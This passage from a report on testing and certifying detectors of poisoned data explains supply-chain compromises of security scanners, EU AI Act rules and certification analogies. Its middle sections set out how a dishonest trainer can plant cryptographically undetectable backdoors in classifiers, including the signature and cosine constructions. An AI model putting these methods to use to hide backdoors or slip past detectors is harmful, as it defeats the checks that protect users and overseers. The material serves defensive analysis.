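The guarantee is useful only if the developer can limit how many items an attacker contributes. The developer could assign items to parts by supplier instead of by content. Each supplier would then influence only one vote, however much data it sent, and the 45 changes in the earlier example would become 45 dishonest suppliers. This requires reliable records of who supplied what and a way to stop one supplier from registering under several names.

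Training takes little extra computing, because each item still goes to only one model. Ghitu and Wicker could train and deploy all 500 of their models in under two hours on one graphics chip. But each answer takes about 500 times as much computing as an answer from a single model. A company with a busy chatbot is unlikely to accept that, but one that sorts a few hundred sensitive documents overnight might.

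## Can the detector itself be tampered with before it is installed?

A test result or formal guarantee applies only to the exact software that the laboratory examined. Customers may run different software, because an attacker can replace the detector before it reaches them and the vendor can update it after the test. Someone may also have tampered with the detector before the laboratory received it.

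### The parts of a detector

A detector usually combines parts from several suppliers, and an attacker can go after any of them:

- Someone who replaces the file of weights can change what the detector flags without touching its code. Because a model is an "uninspectable collection of weights", as Google (2025) puts it, the customer is unlikely to notice.
- Many detectors learn from public collections of attacks. An attacker who adds mislabelled examples could teach the detector to pass anything that contains a certain phrase, which is a backdoor in the detector.
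- The code relies on libraries that other people maintain, and these often run with the same access to company data as the detector.
- Vendors send out new thresholds, word lists and instructions for language-model judges. One changed threshold can in effect switch the detector off.
- If the detector is a hosted service, the vendor can change all of this without telling anyone. Sharif, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, lists providers that quietly substitute weaker models among the problems to solve.

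### Attacks on real scanners

Trivy is a popular free scanner for known security flaws in software. According to GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), an attacker used stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy on 19 March 2026. The attacker also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of a Trivy add-on to code that stole passwords and keys. The malicious version of Trivy was available for about three hours, and the redirected labels for about twelve.

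Users had little chance of noticing the attack. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) explains that the add-on ran the malicious code before the real scan, so the output looked normal. Aqua, which maintains Trivy, had discovered an earlier break-in and replaced its credentials around 1 March, but it missed some. This attacker wanted passwords and left the scanning intact, but an attacker with the same access could have made the scanner ignore chosen files.

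The guardrails-ai library, which developers use to check the inputs and outputs of language models, is closer to the detectors in question. It had a similar problem two months later. GitHub's *Malicious code in guardrails-ai 0.10.1 (supply chain compromise)* (2026) reports that an attacker published a malicious version on 11 May and that security researchers identified it within about two hours. The maintainers found no evidence that user data had leaked through their own systems, but told anyone who had installed that version to treat their computer as compromised.

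A scanner can also fail because of an honest mistake in its code. Picklescan checks downloaded model files for malicious code. GitLab's *Picklescan has pickle parsing logic flaw* (2025) describes a flaw that let malicious files past Picklescan, a second scanner called modelscan, and the online scanner of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Running two of these scanners would not have helped. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) reported three critical flaws in Picklescan that December, and *CVE-2025-71353* (2026), a record from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, describes another in older versions. A test report is therefore of little use if it names the product but not the version.

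### A backdoor that testing cannot find

All these problems could be discovered, and most were found quickly. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* proves that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor much better. In its main example, a bank pays a company to train a model that approves loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change any application slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it, and sells this service to applicants. A detector vendor could likewise sell attackers slight changes to poisoned documents that get them past the detector.

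The first construction uses a digital signature, which anyone can check with a public key but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The trainer adds a routine to the classifier that reads one part of each input as a message and another part as a signature. Almost no input contains a valid signature, so the routine rarely changes the classifier's answer. The key holder can change small details of an input so that it contains a valid signature, which makes the routine give whatever answer the trainer chose.

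The theorem applies to any classifier, assuming that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption. If the assumption is true, no efficient tester who can only query the classifier will find even one input on which the clean and backdoored versions differ. Seeing some of the vendor's altered inputs doesn't help anyone else make a new one.

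More testing can't solve this, because a tester without the key would have to forge a signature, which takes about 2^128 (3 × 10^38) steps for a common type. A laboratory that runs 3,000 independent trials without a miss can still claim a miss rate of at most 0.1% on attacks like those it tested, even while the vendor's customers get past the detector every time. Independent red teams would also fail unless they had the key.

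A tester with the weights might spot the added routine, since this construction does not hide it. The second construction is undetectable even to someone who has the weights and the training data, but the proof covers only simple networks with one hidden layer. One version computes

classifier(*x*) = sign of Σ *wᵢ* · cos( 2π( *gᵢ* · *x* + *bᵢ* ) ),

where the trainer draws the numbers in *gᵢ* and *bᵢ* at random and training sets only the weights *wᵢ*. A dishonest trainer draws each *gᵢ* so that, for a secret key *k*, the product *gᵢ* · *k* is very close to a whole number plus ½. Because

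cos( 2π( *a* + ½ ) ) = −cos( 2π*a* ),

adding *k* to an input reverses the sign of every cosine and therefore the classifier's answer. Telling these *gᵢ* from honest random numbers would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be infeasible, even for quantum computers.

The trainer tampers only with the random numbers and otherwise follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data. An attacker who controlled the software that generates those numbers might therefore plant the backdoor without the vendor's knowledge. In this version, though, anyone who sees an input both before and after the change can get the key by subtracting one from the other.

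### How far the result reaches

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out a bigger problem with the cosine construction. An attacker without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides, so the backdoor is hidden but gives its owner no real advantage.

They describe a different backdoor, for networks with many layers, that does give the key holder an advantage. The key holder can change an input considerably while barely changing the network's output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can efficiently find such a pair of inputs. The clean and backdoored networks are also statistically close, so even unlimited computing power would not help a tester much in telling them apart. If the statistical distance between them were 2%, a tester guessing which one it had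 been given would be right at most 51% of the time.

The proof requires the first layer to be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and language-model detectors don't normally work this way. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the 2022 approach to modern image classifiers, including transformers, the type of network used in today's language models. Bogdanov and colleagues also mention an earlier extension to language models but consider it far from practical.

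A laboratory that can only query a detector therefore cannot rule out a backdoor planted by the vendor. Access to the weights is still worth demanding, because most backdoors are cruder than these and scanners like those in TrojAI catch some of them. The laboratory's report should say that any detection rate applies only to attackers who have no help from the vendor. A customer worried about the vendor could run a second detector from an unrelated company and reject anything that either one flags. A secret key for one detector would be useless against the other, but the customer would get more false alarms.

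Outsiders who can only poison the detector's training data are in a weaker position than the vendor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers whose secret rule for what counts as a trigger reaches the model only through the labels of training examples. These attackers can't plant a rule that is too hard for anyone to learn, because the model has to learn it from the examples. If training on 1,000 labelled examples does plant the rule, a tester who has the weights and as many labelled examples can repeat the training and get a working copy of the rule.

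Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with this. The attacker's success and the tester's reconstruction improved together when the secret rule was easy, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard. But the tester first needs examples of triggers, which usually come from a red team or from investigating an attack. The result is therefore useful for cleaning up after an incident, but it does not give a laboratory a way to find a backdoor that nobody has seen triggered.

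### Removing a backdoor without finding it

People wash their hands without knowing whether there are germs on them. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, use this comparison to introduce methods that remove a backdoor without detecting it. They start from an old technique for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, and is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 37 + 45 safely, the user picks a random number, say 80, and asks the program for three other results:

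37 + 80 = 17, 45 − 80 = 65, 17 + 65 = 82 (all modulo 100).

All three answers are right about 0.85³ = 61% of the time. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common result, which is almost certain to be correct. Sabotaging the answer to 37 + 45 doesn't help an attacker, because the user never asks for that sum directly.

Goldwasser and colleagues do something similar for models that predict a number. If the true values are close to a linear function of the input, the user can query the model at two random points on a line through the input of interest and extrapolate from the two predictions to that input. Repeating this and taking the median removes the influence of any backdoor. The method needs no new training data, but it magnifies ordinary errors. With 1,000 input features, the basic version guarantees only that the error is at most 20,000 times the model's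 usual error.

They prove similar results for polynomials and for some simple yes-or-no rules, such as shallow decision trees. The methods assume nothing about how the attacker built the model, but they do assume that the true answers follow one of these patterns. Nobody has shown that the difference between poisoned and harmless text follows such a pattern, so a buyer can't yet clean a text detector this way.

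Two other common remedies are also limited. Averaging the detector's answers over noisy copies of an input blocks backdoors that rely on changes smaller than the noise, but a trainer who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that uses larger changes. Further training by the buyer on trusted data may not remove a backdoor either. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* shows that a trainer can build any network in a form that further training leaves unchanged, though the buyer might notice that the training had no effect.

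### What signatures and records prove

Several practical checks can connect the detector a customer runs to the one a laboratory tested. Each proves something fairly narrow.

| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of all files | The customer has the same files as the laboratory | Whether those files are safe |
| Digital signature | Someone with the vendor's signing key approved the files | Whether a thief used the key, or someone tampered earlier |
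| Build provenance | Which source code and build system produced the package | Whether malicious code ran during the build |
| Independent rebuild | The package matches its source code | Whether the source code is malicious |
| Bill of materials | Which components the vendor lists | Whether the list is complete and the components are safe |
| Repeated training | The stated data and procedure produce this model | Whether the data or the starting model contains poison |

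The laboratory can print the cryptographic hashes of the files it tested in its report, so that customers can compare them with the hashes of the files they receive. Any change to a file almost certainly changes its hash. In the Trivy attack, people who had requested the scanner's container image by its hash were safe. But some users who had locked the add-on to an old, clean version could still have received malicious code, because that version fetched another component by its version label. A detector's list of hashes has to cover its weights, threshold, word lists and any instructions to a judge. If the detector downloads new rules when it starts, the hashes in the report don't cover them.

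Companies have begun to sign models. NVIDIA signs every model in its catalogue, using a list of hashes that covers the weights, configuration and tokenizer. IBM's *Signature verification* describes the signing of its own models as experimental. Some systems also record each signing in a public log, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains. The log helps after a key theft because it shows when each file was signed. GitHub told Trivy users to check the signing date as well as the signer, since a signature from 1 March could not have come from the attack on 19 March. Signing does not protect users from a backdoor that the vendor put in its own model, because the signature would still be valid.

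Build provenance is a signed record of how a software package was built. In SLSA, a widely used framework for such records, level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign the record. Level 3 also requires that one build can't influence another or reach the signing key. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) describes an attack that exploited the difference between these levels. On 11 May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a web software project, all with valid provenance records. The records correctly named the project's source code and build process, because the attackers' code was running inside that process.

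According to SLSA, a build service that met level 3 would have blocked the route the attackers used. Even so, the record would not show whether the source code was harmless. An independent rebuild would have been a good check in the Trivy case, because the attacker never added the malicious code to the main source. Users who built the scanner themselves were unaffected.

A bill of materials lists a product's components. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published guidance in May on what such a list should contain for an AI system. The guidance is voluntary, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026). A bill of materials doesn't prevent an attack, but a buyer with a good one could have checked within minutes whether its detector contained the malicious version of guardrails-ai.

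### Training the detector again

The strongest check on the vendor is for someone else to repeat the training, which is practical for small detectors such as DataSentinel. The second trainer has to choose the random numbers, or generate them jointly with the vendor, because otherwise the vendor could supply numbers that contain a backdoor. The two sets of weights may still differ slightly because graphics chips can round the same calculation differently, so it may be simpler to give customers the second trainer's copy. That copy would still inherit any poison in the training data or in the pre-trained model it started from, and customers would have to trust the second trainer.

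The customer of a hosted detector has no files to hash or weights to compare, but can send the same test items every week and check whether the scores change. A change shows that the vendor has altered something. Identical scores are weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because a different model might give the same scores on those items, or the vendor might recognise them. Sharif proposes that the service sign each answer with a key tied to one particular copy of the model, but this is an individual's draft, not an adopted standard. Until vendors offer something like this, a laboratory can report only how a hosted detector performed on the dates of the test.

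## What do current laws and standards require, and what do today's certificates cover?

A company can currently choose which of the tests described so far to run, if any. The EU's AI Act will require providers of certain AI systems to defend them against poisoned data, but it does not set a detection rate. Most other documents on AI security are voluntary.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has detailed rules for "high-risk" systems. Some of these do sensitive work listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, assessing creditworthiness or running critical infrastructure. Others are medical devices, toys, lifts or other products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, or safety components of those products.

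Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act, reproduced in a guide by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change how they work. Where appropriate, the provider needs measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks. The article names data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components), inputs designed to make the model make mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality.

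Detection is therefore only one of five kinds of measure, and it is required only "where appropriate". A provider that collects all its own data might argue that it doesn't need a poison filter. Lewis Silkin, another law firm, comments that the Act contains little explanation of these attacks or of which measures would be appropriate.

The article also doesn't name indirect prompt injection, although instructions hidden in a document could count as input designed to cause a model to make mistakes. It is unclear whether a dishonest supplier hired by the provider counts as an unauthorised third party.

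The duty falls on the provider of the high-risk system, not on the company that sold it a detector. A detector could be high-risk if it were a safety component, but an amendment to the Act in July 2026 narrowed that term to systems meant to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Few filters for web text would qualify. The Act is more likely to affect detector vendors through their customers, who will want evidence for their own files.

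Article 15 also doesn't apply to a general-purpose language model as such. Since August 2025, providers have had to publish a summary of their training content, but a summary would not reveal 250 planted documents.

### When the rules apply

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, postponed the high-risk rules. Its recitals, which explain the reasons for the law, cite late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those under the product laws in Annex I. As of December 2026, no provider has to comply with Article 15 yet.

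These dates are fixed, so the rules will apply even if the standards aren't ready. A high-risk system put on the market before the relevant date is exempt from the Act unless the company later changes its design significantly, though systems for public authorities face stricter rules. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 might therefore never have to meet Article 15, even if its training data is poisoned.

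### How a standard becomes evidence of compliance

Article 15 leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which turn the law's requirements into specifications. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes how such a standard comes about:

1. The Commission asks the European standards organisations to write a standard and tells them which legal requirements it should cover.
2. For the AI Act, two of these organisations, CEN and CENELEC, draft the text in a joint committee of experts from industry, academia and civil society.
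3. After they publish the standard, the Commission checks it against the Act.
4. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

The last step creates a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must accept that a system built to the standard meets the matching requirements of the Act unless they can prove otherwise. Suppose a hiring tool follows every clause of a harmonised cybersecurity standard, but poisoned data has trained it to favour graduates of one school. The attack alone would probably not show that the provider broke the law, because the standard might not have required a defence that would have stopped it.

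The presumption applies to a requirement only to the extent that the standard covers it, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*. If a standard covered poisoned training data but did not cover retrieved documents, following it would create no presumption about retrieved documents. Providers may also show compliance without following the standard, but they then lose the presumption.

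According to the amending law, a product containing high-risk AI does not automatically have to go to an independent assessment body. If the law governing the product allows it, the manufacturer can rely on harmonised standards instead. A declaration of conformity may therefore be the manufacturer's statement about its own product rather than a third party's certificate.

### The draft European standard

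prEN 18282, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, is the draft standard meant to support Article 15(5). According to the scope of the May 2026 text, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the standard will provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves a given security goal. If they are specific enough, these criteria would give buyers of detectors what they need.

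The draft covers more than Article 15 explicitly mentions. Its definition of data poisoning includes poisoned data that a system retrieves while running, so the gardening page from the first section could count as poisoning whether a developer trained on it or an assistant fetched it later. The draft also defines indirect prompt injection and has a short clause on threats to generative models.

The contents list has separate headings for preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling data poisoning attacks, and all five sections begin within three pages. "Detect" means a measure *intended* to identify an actual or attempted attack, for example by monitoring the system or looking for unusual data. A filter that misses 99% of poison would still meet that definition. Whether it is good enough depends on the testing clauses.

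Those clauses include "Poisoning resistance testing", which appears from its title to test outcomes for the whole system. No separate heading covers testing a detector. A provider with a useless filter could perhaps pass because its training method resists poison. Testing the whole system makes sense for a law about AI systems, but another customer would learn little about the filter from the result, because they train a different model on different data.

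Other headings, such as those on assumptions about the attacker's knowledge and on red-team tests, fit the lessons of adaptive testing. The clause on acceptance criteria matters most to a buyer, but it and the clause on poisoning resistance each take up less than a page. That is too short to set separate pass marks for images, web text and source code, each with an operating point and a number of trials. Providers will probably have to set many of the limits themselves.

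The draft's principles let a provider replace a technique that is not reasonably attainable with another, if it justifies the choice in the technical documentation. They also give no guarantee against all possible attacks, which is realistic given how well adaptive attackers have done against published detectors. Under these two principles, though, the promised criteria may end up being objective mainly in the sense that an assessor can check whether the provider documented its reasons.

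### Where the draft stands

DIN, Germany's standards body, published the draft on 15 May 2026 and took comments until 15 July, according to its *Artificial intelligence* (2026). It sells copies from €149.80. The catalogue entry from the comment period gives 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date for the final standard. CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have announced the result of the consultation by early December. A list of AI standards from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, still shows prEN 18282 as under development.

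The first version of prEN 18282 may keep faults that reviewers have already pointed out. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) described a temporary shortcut that lets them skip the final vote on an AI standard if the consultation ends in approval, and leave the comments for the next version. If they do this with prEN 18282, a complaint that the acceptance criteria are too vague would not change the first version companies have to work with.

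If the standard is published in January, the Commission would have less than eleven months to review it before the first high-risk rules apply. Outsiders have also found the process hard to follow. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed the Commission on this in November 2026.

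### Security rules for the detector itself

Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, is more likely to apply directly to a detector vendor. It takes full effect in December 2027 and covers hardware and software sold in the EU, which would probably include a detector that customers install. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* describes draft standards from August 2026 for 17 product categories, including security products. Several of the drafts require modern cryptography, secure default settings, a bill of materials and a way to update the product after sale. These requirements address the tampering described in the previous section, but a detector could meet all of them and still miss most poisoned data.

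The amending regulation repeats a rule that a high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements is deemed to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, but only to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers them. A buyer who is told that a system complies this way should check whether the declaration mentions poisoning.

### Voluntary standards and guidance

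ETSI, one of the three European standards organisations, has already finished a standard for AI security. EN 304 223 contains 13 principles for the life of an AI system, from design to retirement, and Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026) lists data poisoning and indirect prompt injection among the risks that motivated it. The standard applies to systems based on deep neural networks, including generative AI. Management Solutions' *AI cybersecurity standard (ETSI EN 304 223)*, a consultancy's summary, mentions structured robustness tests, traceable datasets and reviews of logs for anomalies, but gives no minimum detection rate.

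An assessor also needs a method for judging whether an organisation follows the standard. In January 2026, ETSI was still working on one, TS 104 216, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. Without it, two assessors could reasonably demand different evidence for the same principle.

Voluntary standards can become law. As IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* explains, Australia based mandatory rules for internet-connected consumer devices on an earlier ETSI standard. Those rules took effect in March 2026. A government could do the same with EN 304 223, but would first have to turn its broad principles into enforceable requirements.

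In the United States, NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, AI 100-2, sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities and by the stage at which they happen. A tester can use it to write a threat model. In 2025, NIST also began adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI systems. That May, US security agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published guidance on securing AI data, including advice on tracking its origin and digitally signing it.

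ISO and IEC, the international standards organisations, are writing ISO/IEC 27090, a guidance document on AI security threats. The European draft takes its definition of data poisoning from that document, with small changes, and in May 2026 still listed it as a draft.

The table shows the force of each document.

| Document | Force | What it offers a buyer of a detector |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | A duty on some customers to detect attacks "where appropriate" |
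| Cyber Resilience Act | Binding, with full effect from December 2027 | Minimum security for the detector's own software |
| prEN 18282 | Draft, not yet binding or certifiable | A possible test of how well a whole system resists poison |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Advisory, with an assessment method in development in January 2026 | Principles for securing an AI system |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Advisory | Terms for describing attacks |
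| NIST's AI security controls | Advisory | Security measures to choose from |
| 2025 guidance on AI data security | Advisory | Advice on protecting and tracing data |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Advisory, a draft in May 2026 | Guidance on threats to AI systems |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Certifiable | Evidence of how a company manages AI |

### Certifying a company and certifying a product

ISO/IEC 42001, the only document in the table for which companies already hold certificates, is a standard for management systems. It requires an organisation to set a policy for AI, assign responsibilities, assess risks, set objectives, audit itself and correct its shortcomings. Auditors from the certification body read records and interview staff to check whether the organisation does these things within a stated scope.

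Suppose a vendor requires its poison filter to catch half of the attacks in an internal test. The filter catches 52%, and the vendor records the result, discusses it at a management meeting and plans improvements. An auditor could approve that process. A product certifier that required 90% detection at a false-positive rate of 1% would run the filter, measure the same 52% and refuse the certificate.

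Conversely, a small team with poor records might build an excellent detector that passes the product test, yet be unable to get a management certificate. A management certificate is still useful because a well-run vendor is more likely to notice when an update breaks its filter. It also stays valid while the vendor releases new versions, whereas a product certificate should name the version the laboratory tested.

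ISO/IEC 42001 is not enough to meet even the AI Act's rules on management. The European Commission considers its aims and definitions out of line with the quality management system that the Act requires, and asked for a separate standard. The result is EN 18286, which EVS's *EN 18286 supporting compliance with the AI Act* (2026) calls the first of its kind. Like ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 covers how a provider runs its organisation and sets no detection rate for a filter.

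### One data supplier's certificate

In April 2026, a Seattle company that sells AI training data announced that it had received ISO/IEC 42001 certification. It already held certificates for managing information security and privacy. The announcement cites all three as reasons to trust the integrity and provenance of the company's data.

This is partly fair for provenance, because good records make it easier to remove a bad contributor's data later. But the announcement doesn't mention poisoning, name a detector or give a detection rate, and ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require a supplier to publish this information. A customer can't tell from the certificate whether the company screens contributions for planted content, or how much any screening misses.

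The gap matters for attacks like Phantom Transfer. A contributor could follow every instruction, sign every consent form and submit harmless-looking answers that still shift a model's preferences. The dataset would then be poisoned even though the supplier had kept accurate records and completed its procedures.

A customer can ask for the certificate's scope statement, which shows which parts of the business the auditors covered. The customer can also ask which checks the supplier runs on incoming data, what thresholds they use, and what an independent test of that version of the checks found. The certificate doesn't include these details, but a supplier with a working management system should have them on file.

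### No certificate for detectors yet

A search in December 2026 found no scheme that certifies detectors of data poisoning or indirect prompt injection as products. The closest provision in EU law is Article 42 of the AI Act. According to The Art of Service's *Harmonised standards and presumption of conformity*, an AI system certified under the EU's Cybersecurity Act is presumed to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirement. That certificate would be for the AI system, and a detector inside it would count only as one of the system's defences.

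A private laboratory is free to start a certification scheme for detectors, but it would need a written requirement that names the attacks, the type of data, the attacker's access and the operating point. None of the documents in the table supplies one. Until then, a vendor that advertises a "certified" detector is probably referring to its management system, the general security of its software or a formal guarantee. Buyers can find out which by asking for the certificate's scope and the exact requirement it is based on.

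## How do other industries certify detectors against attackers, and what would carry over?

Companies that check identities online buy tools that detect whether the face in a video belongs to a live person in front of the camera. Laboratories attack these tools with masks and doctored video, then certify the ones that withstand the attacks. This process is probably the closest existing model for certifying a detector of poisoned data.

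### Fake faces and injected video

The standard *Biometric presentation attack detection* (ISO/IEC 30107-3, 2023) explains how to test tools against presentation attacks, in which an impostor shows the camera a photograph, a screen or a mask. *Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN/TS 18099, 2024) covers injection attacks, in which the impostor bypasses the camera and feeds false video into the data stream.

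ISO/IEC 30107-3 groups fakes into "species". All fake fingerprints made in the same way from the same materials belong to one species, whoever's fingers they copy. The laboratory calculates a separate error rate for each:

error rate = fakes of the species accepted as genuine / fakes of the species presented.

It can then report the error rate for the most successful species that an attacker of a given ability could make. In the standard's example, one system catches every fake from nine species but none from a tenth, so it catches 90% overall. Another catches 85% of the fakes from every species. The first has the better average, but an attacker who discovers the tenth species will get past it every time. On its worst species, the first system has an error rate of 100%, compared with 15% for the second.

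ISO/IEC also warn that no laboratory can test a representative sample of fakes. Small changes in the thickness, moisture or mixture of today's materials could produce tens of thousands of kinds of fake fingerprint, and error rates measured on one set of fakes don't apply to another. Two laboratories may get different results for the same product because one is better at making fakes.

For injected video, each attack type combines an injection method with a kind of false video, so a laboratory with three methods and four kinds of video has twelve types to choose from. CEN also includes tests with genuine users, because a tool could stop every attack by rejecting everybody.

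Most buyers see only a test level. ISO/IEC 30107-3 defines no levels, although vendors often write as if it did. According to VU Security's *ISO/IEC 30107-3*, a vendor's guide, "Level 1" and "Level 2" belong to the test programme of one laboratory, iBeta. iBeta rates injection attacks by adding up weights for factors such as the time and expertise they need. A sponsored article, Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), quotes iBeta's assistant director as saying that Level 2 ("Substantial") covers totals up to about 39 and Level 3 ("High") up to about 49. A fake webcam is a Level 2 attack, while Level 3 includes attacks that alter the phone's operating system.

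Several vendors have passed such tests. Biometric Update's *IAD vendors turn to standards testing as biometric injection attacks grow* reports that the French laboratory CLR Labs certified Veridas, Innovatrics and ShareID at the High level. Another laboratory, BixeLab, tested HyperVerge at Level 2 and also tested products from Idemia Public Security and Advance.AI. Veridas says European rules on remote identity checks make the test mandatory, and that banks must comply with a new anti-money-laundering framework from 10 July 2027. Vendors of poison detectors face no comparable deadline.

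The article gives no error rates for any of these products. A buyer who knows only the level can't tell how often the product rejects genuine customers or which attack came closest to succeeding. Levels from different laboratories are also hard to compare. For example, iProov (2026) advertised a result above CEN's High level alongside a "Level 4" from another evaluator, Ingenium.

A certificate should state which edition of the standard it refers to, because the name alone can be ambiguous. CEN approved the first edition provisionally, for an initial three years. The US standards body ANSI lists a later edition that revises it, and Sweden's catalogue entry, SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection*, is dated 2026.

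### Scoring the attacker's effort

The weights come from an older idea called attack potential, a score for the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment an attack needs. Common Criteria (2022), an international system for evaluating the security of IT products, provides a points table for calculating this score. The table below applies those points to two invented attacks on a poison detector.

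| Factor | Detector anyone can download | Hosted detector with limited access |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Two weeks: 2 | Two months: 7 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Restricted: 3 |
| Opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 8 | 20 |

Totals up to 9 count as Basic, 10 to 13 as Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 as Moderate, 20 to 24 as High, and higher totals as Beyond High. The product fails all five levels of testing if the 8-point attack succeeds, but only the top level if the lowest-scoring successful attack totals 20 points.

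With this scale, a certificate could state how much effort the detector withstood, which would settle much of the argument about unlimited budgets. The scale would also show how much a vendor gains by restricting access. But the points are rough, and Common Criteria warns that the values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for a particular technology. The points are also not interchangeable with iBeta's weights, under which a High test covers attacks up to about 49 points.

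The time an attack takes is sometimes easy to calculate. In an example from the methodology, a terminal accepts four-digit codes with no repeated digits and no simple sequences, which leaves 5,026 possibilities. An attacker who can make 60 guesses an hour needs about 42 hours on average. Nobody can count the wordings that might get past a text detector, so a laboratory has to ask people to try to get past it.

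Scores can also fall after the test. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) scores finding an attack separately from repeating it, then adds the two. Repeating an attack becomes much easier once someone puts a script online. Reusing a text that gets past a detector takes almost no effort.

AI agents may lower the first part of the score too. If an agent let a layman carry out the 20-point attack in the same time, the expertise points would drop from 6 to 0 and the total to 14. Testers should therefore date each score and report whether they used AI agents.

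### Testing anti-malware products

Anti-malware testers deal with attacks and products that change all the time, a problem that face-recognition testers mostly avoid. They commonly collect recent malware for each test and repeat the tests several times a year, since a product can recognise old files from a list.

The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose working group includes both vendors and testers, has written rules for testing malware detectors. Its *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019) requires testers to send vendors a test plan at least five business days before a test starts. The plan must state where the samples come from, how the tester will confirm that they are malicious, and whether vendors can dispute the results. AMTSO considers it unfair to show the samples to only some vendors in advance.

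Vendors who formally take part must disclose anything that would make the tested product differ from the one customers get. AMTSO calls a specially prepared version a "golden sample". Vendors must also disclose features that could distort a test, such as code that treats files differently if testers are known to use their names. During the test, vendors may release ordinary updates but may not tune the product to the test. All these rules would suit poison detectors with few changes.

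AMTSO's *Best Practices for Testing in-the-Cloud Security Products* (2016) points out that a tester can't freeze a product that relies on the vendor's servers and so can't repeat a test under the same conditions. A certification test of a hosted poison detector would have the same problem. AMTSO's *Best Practices for Dynamic Testing* (2016) recommends running live malware on a computer, which is more realistic than having the product scan a file. For poisoned data, the equivalent is to train a model on whatever the detector let through.

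AMTSO's approval of a test means only that the tester followed the rules. The standard states that it does not assure accurate results.

### Certified products that failed

In the 2000s, British banks relied on certificates that the PIN terminals in shops were secure. Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008), in *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities*, describe how they bought two popular models on eBay and broke the security of both. The card and the terminal exchanged data without encryption, so anyone who tapped the connection could record the PIN and copy the card's magnetic strip. The basic tool was a paper clip, and the recording equipment cost a couple of hundred pounds. According to their paper, as quoted in ITPro's *Chip and PIN terminals hacked*, such an attack should have needed $25,000.

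The terminals had tamper sensors, but these mostly protected the banks' secrets, not the customer's PIN. A laboratory could make a similar mistake with a poison detector, for example by testing the filter thoroughly but overlooking a route that lets some documents bypass it.

The certificates were also less official than they looked. Visa had approved both terminals, and one was also described as Common Criteria approved. But GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that oversaw Common Criteria in the UK, did not know about the device. APACS, a trade association for banks, had certified it based on a secret report from a laboratory it would not name. APACS refused to withdraw the certification after the researchers reported the flaw, and the industry argued that the attacks would not harm cardholders. A buyer can guard against unofficial certificates by checking that a product appears on the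 scheme's own public list.

A certificate can even be a bad sign. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Benjamin Edelman examined more than 500,000 popular websites, some of which had privacy seals from a company called TRUSTe. SiteAdvisor, an automated checking service, rated 5.4% of the sites with a TRUSTe seal as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest.

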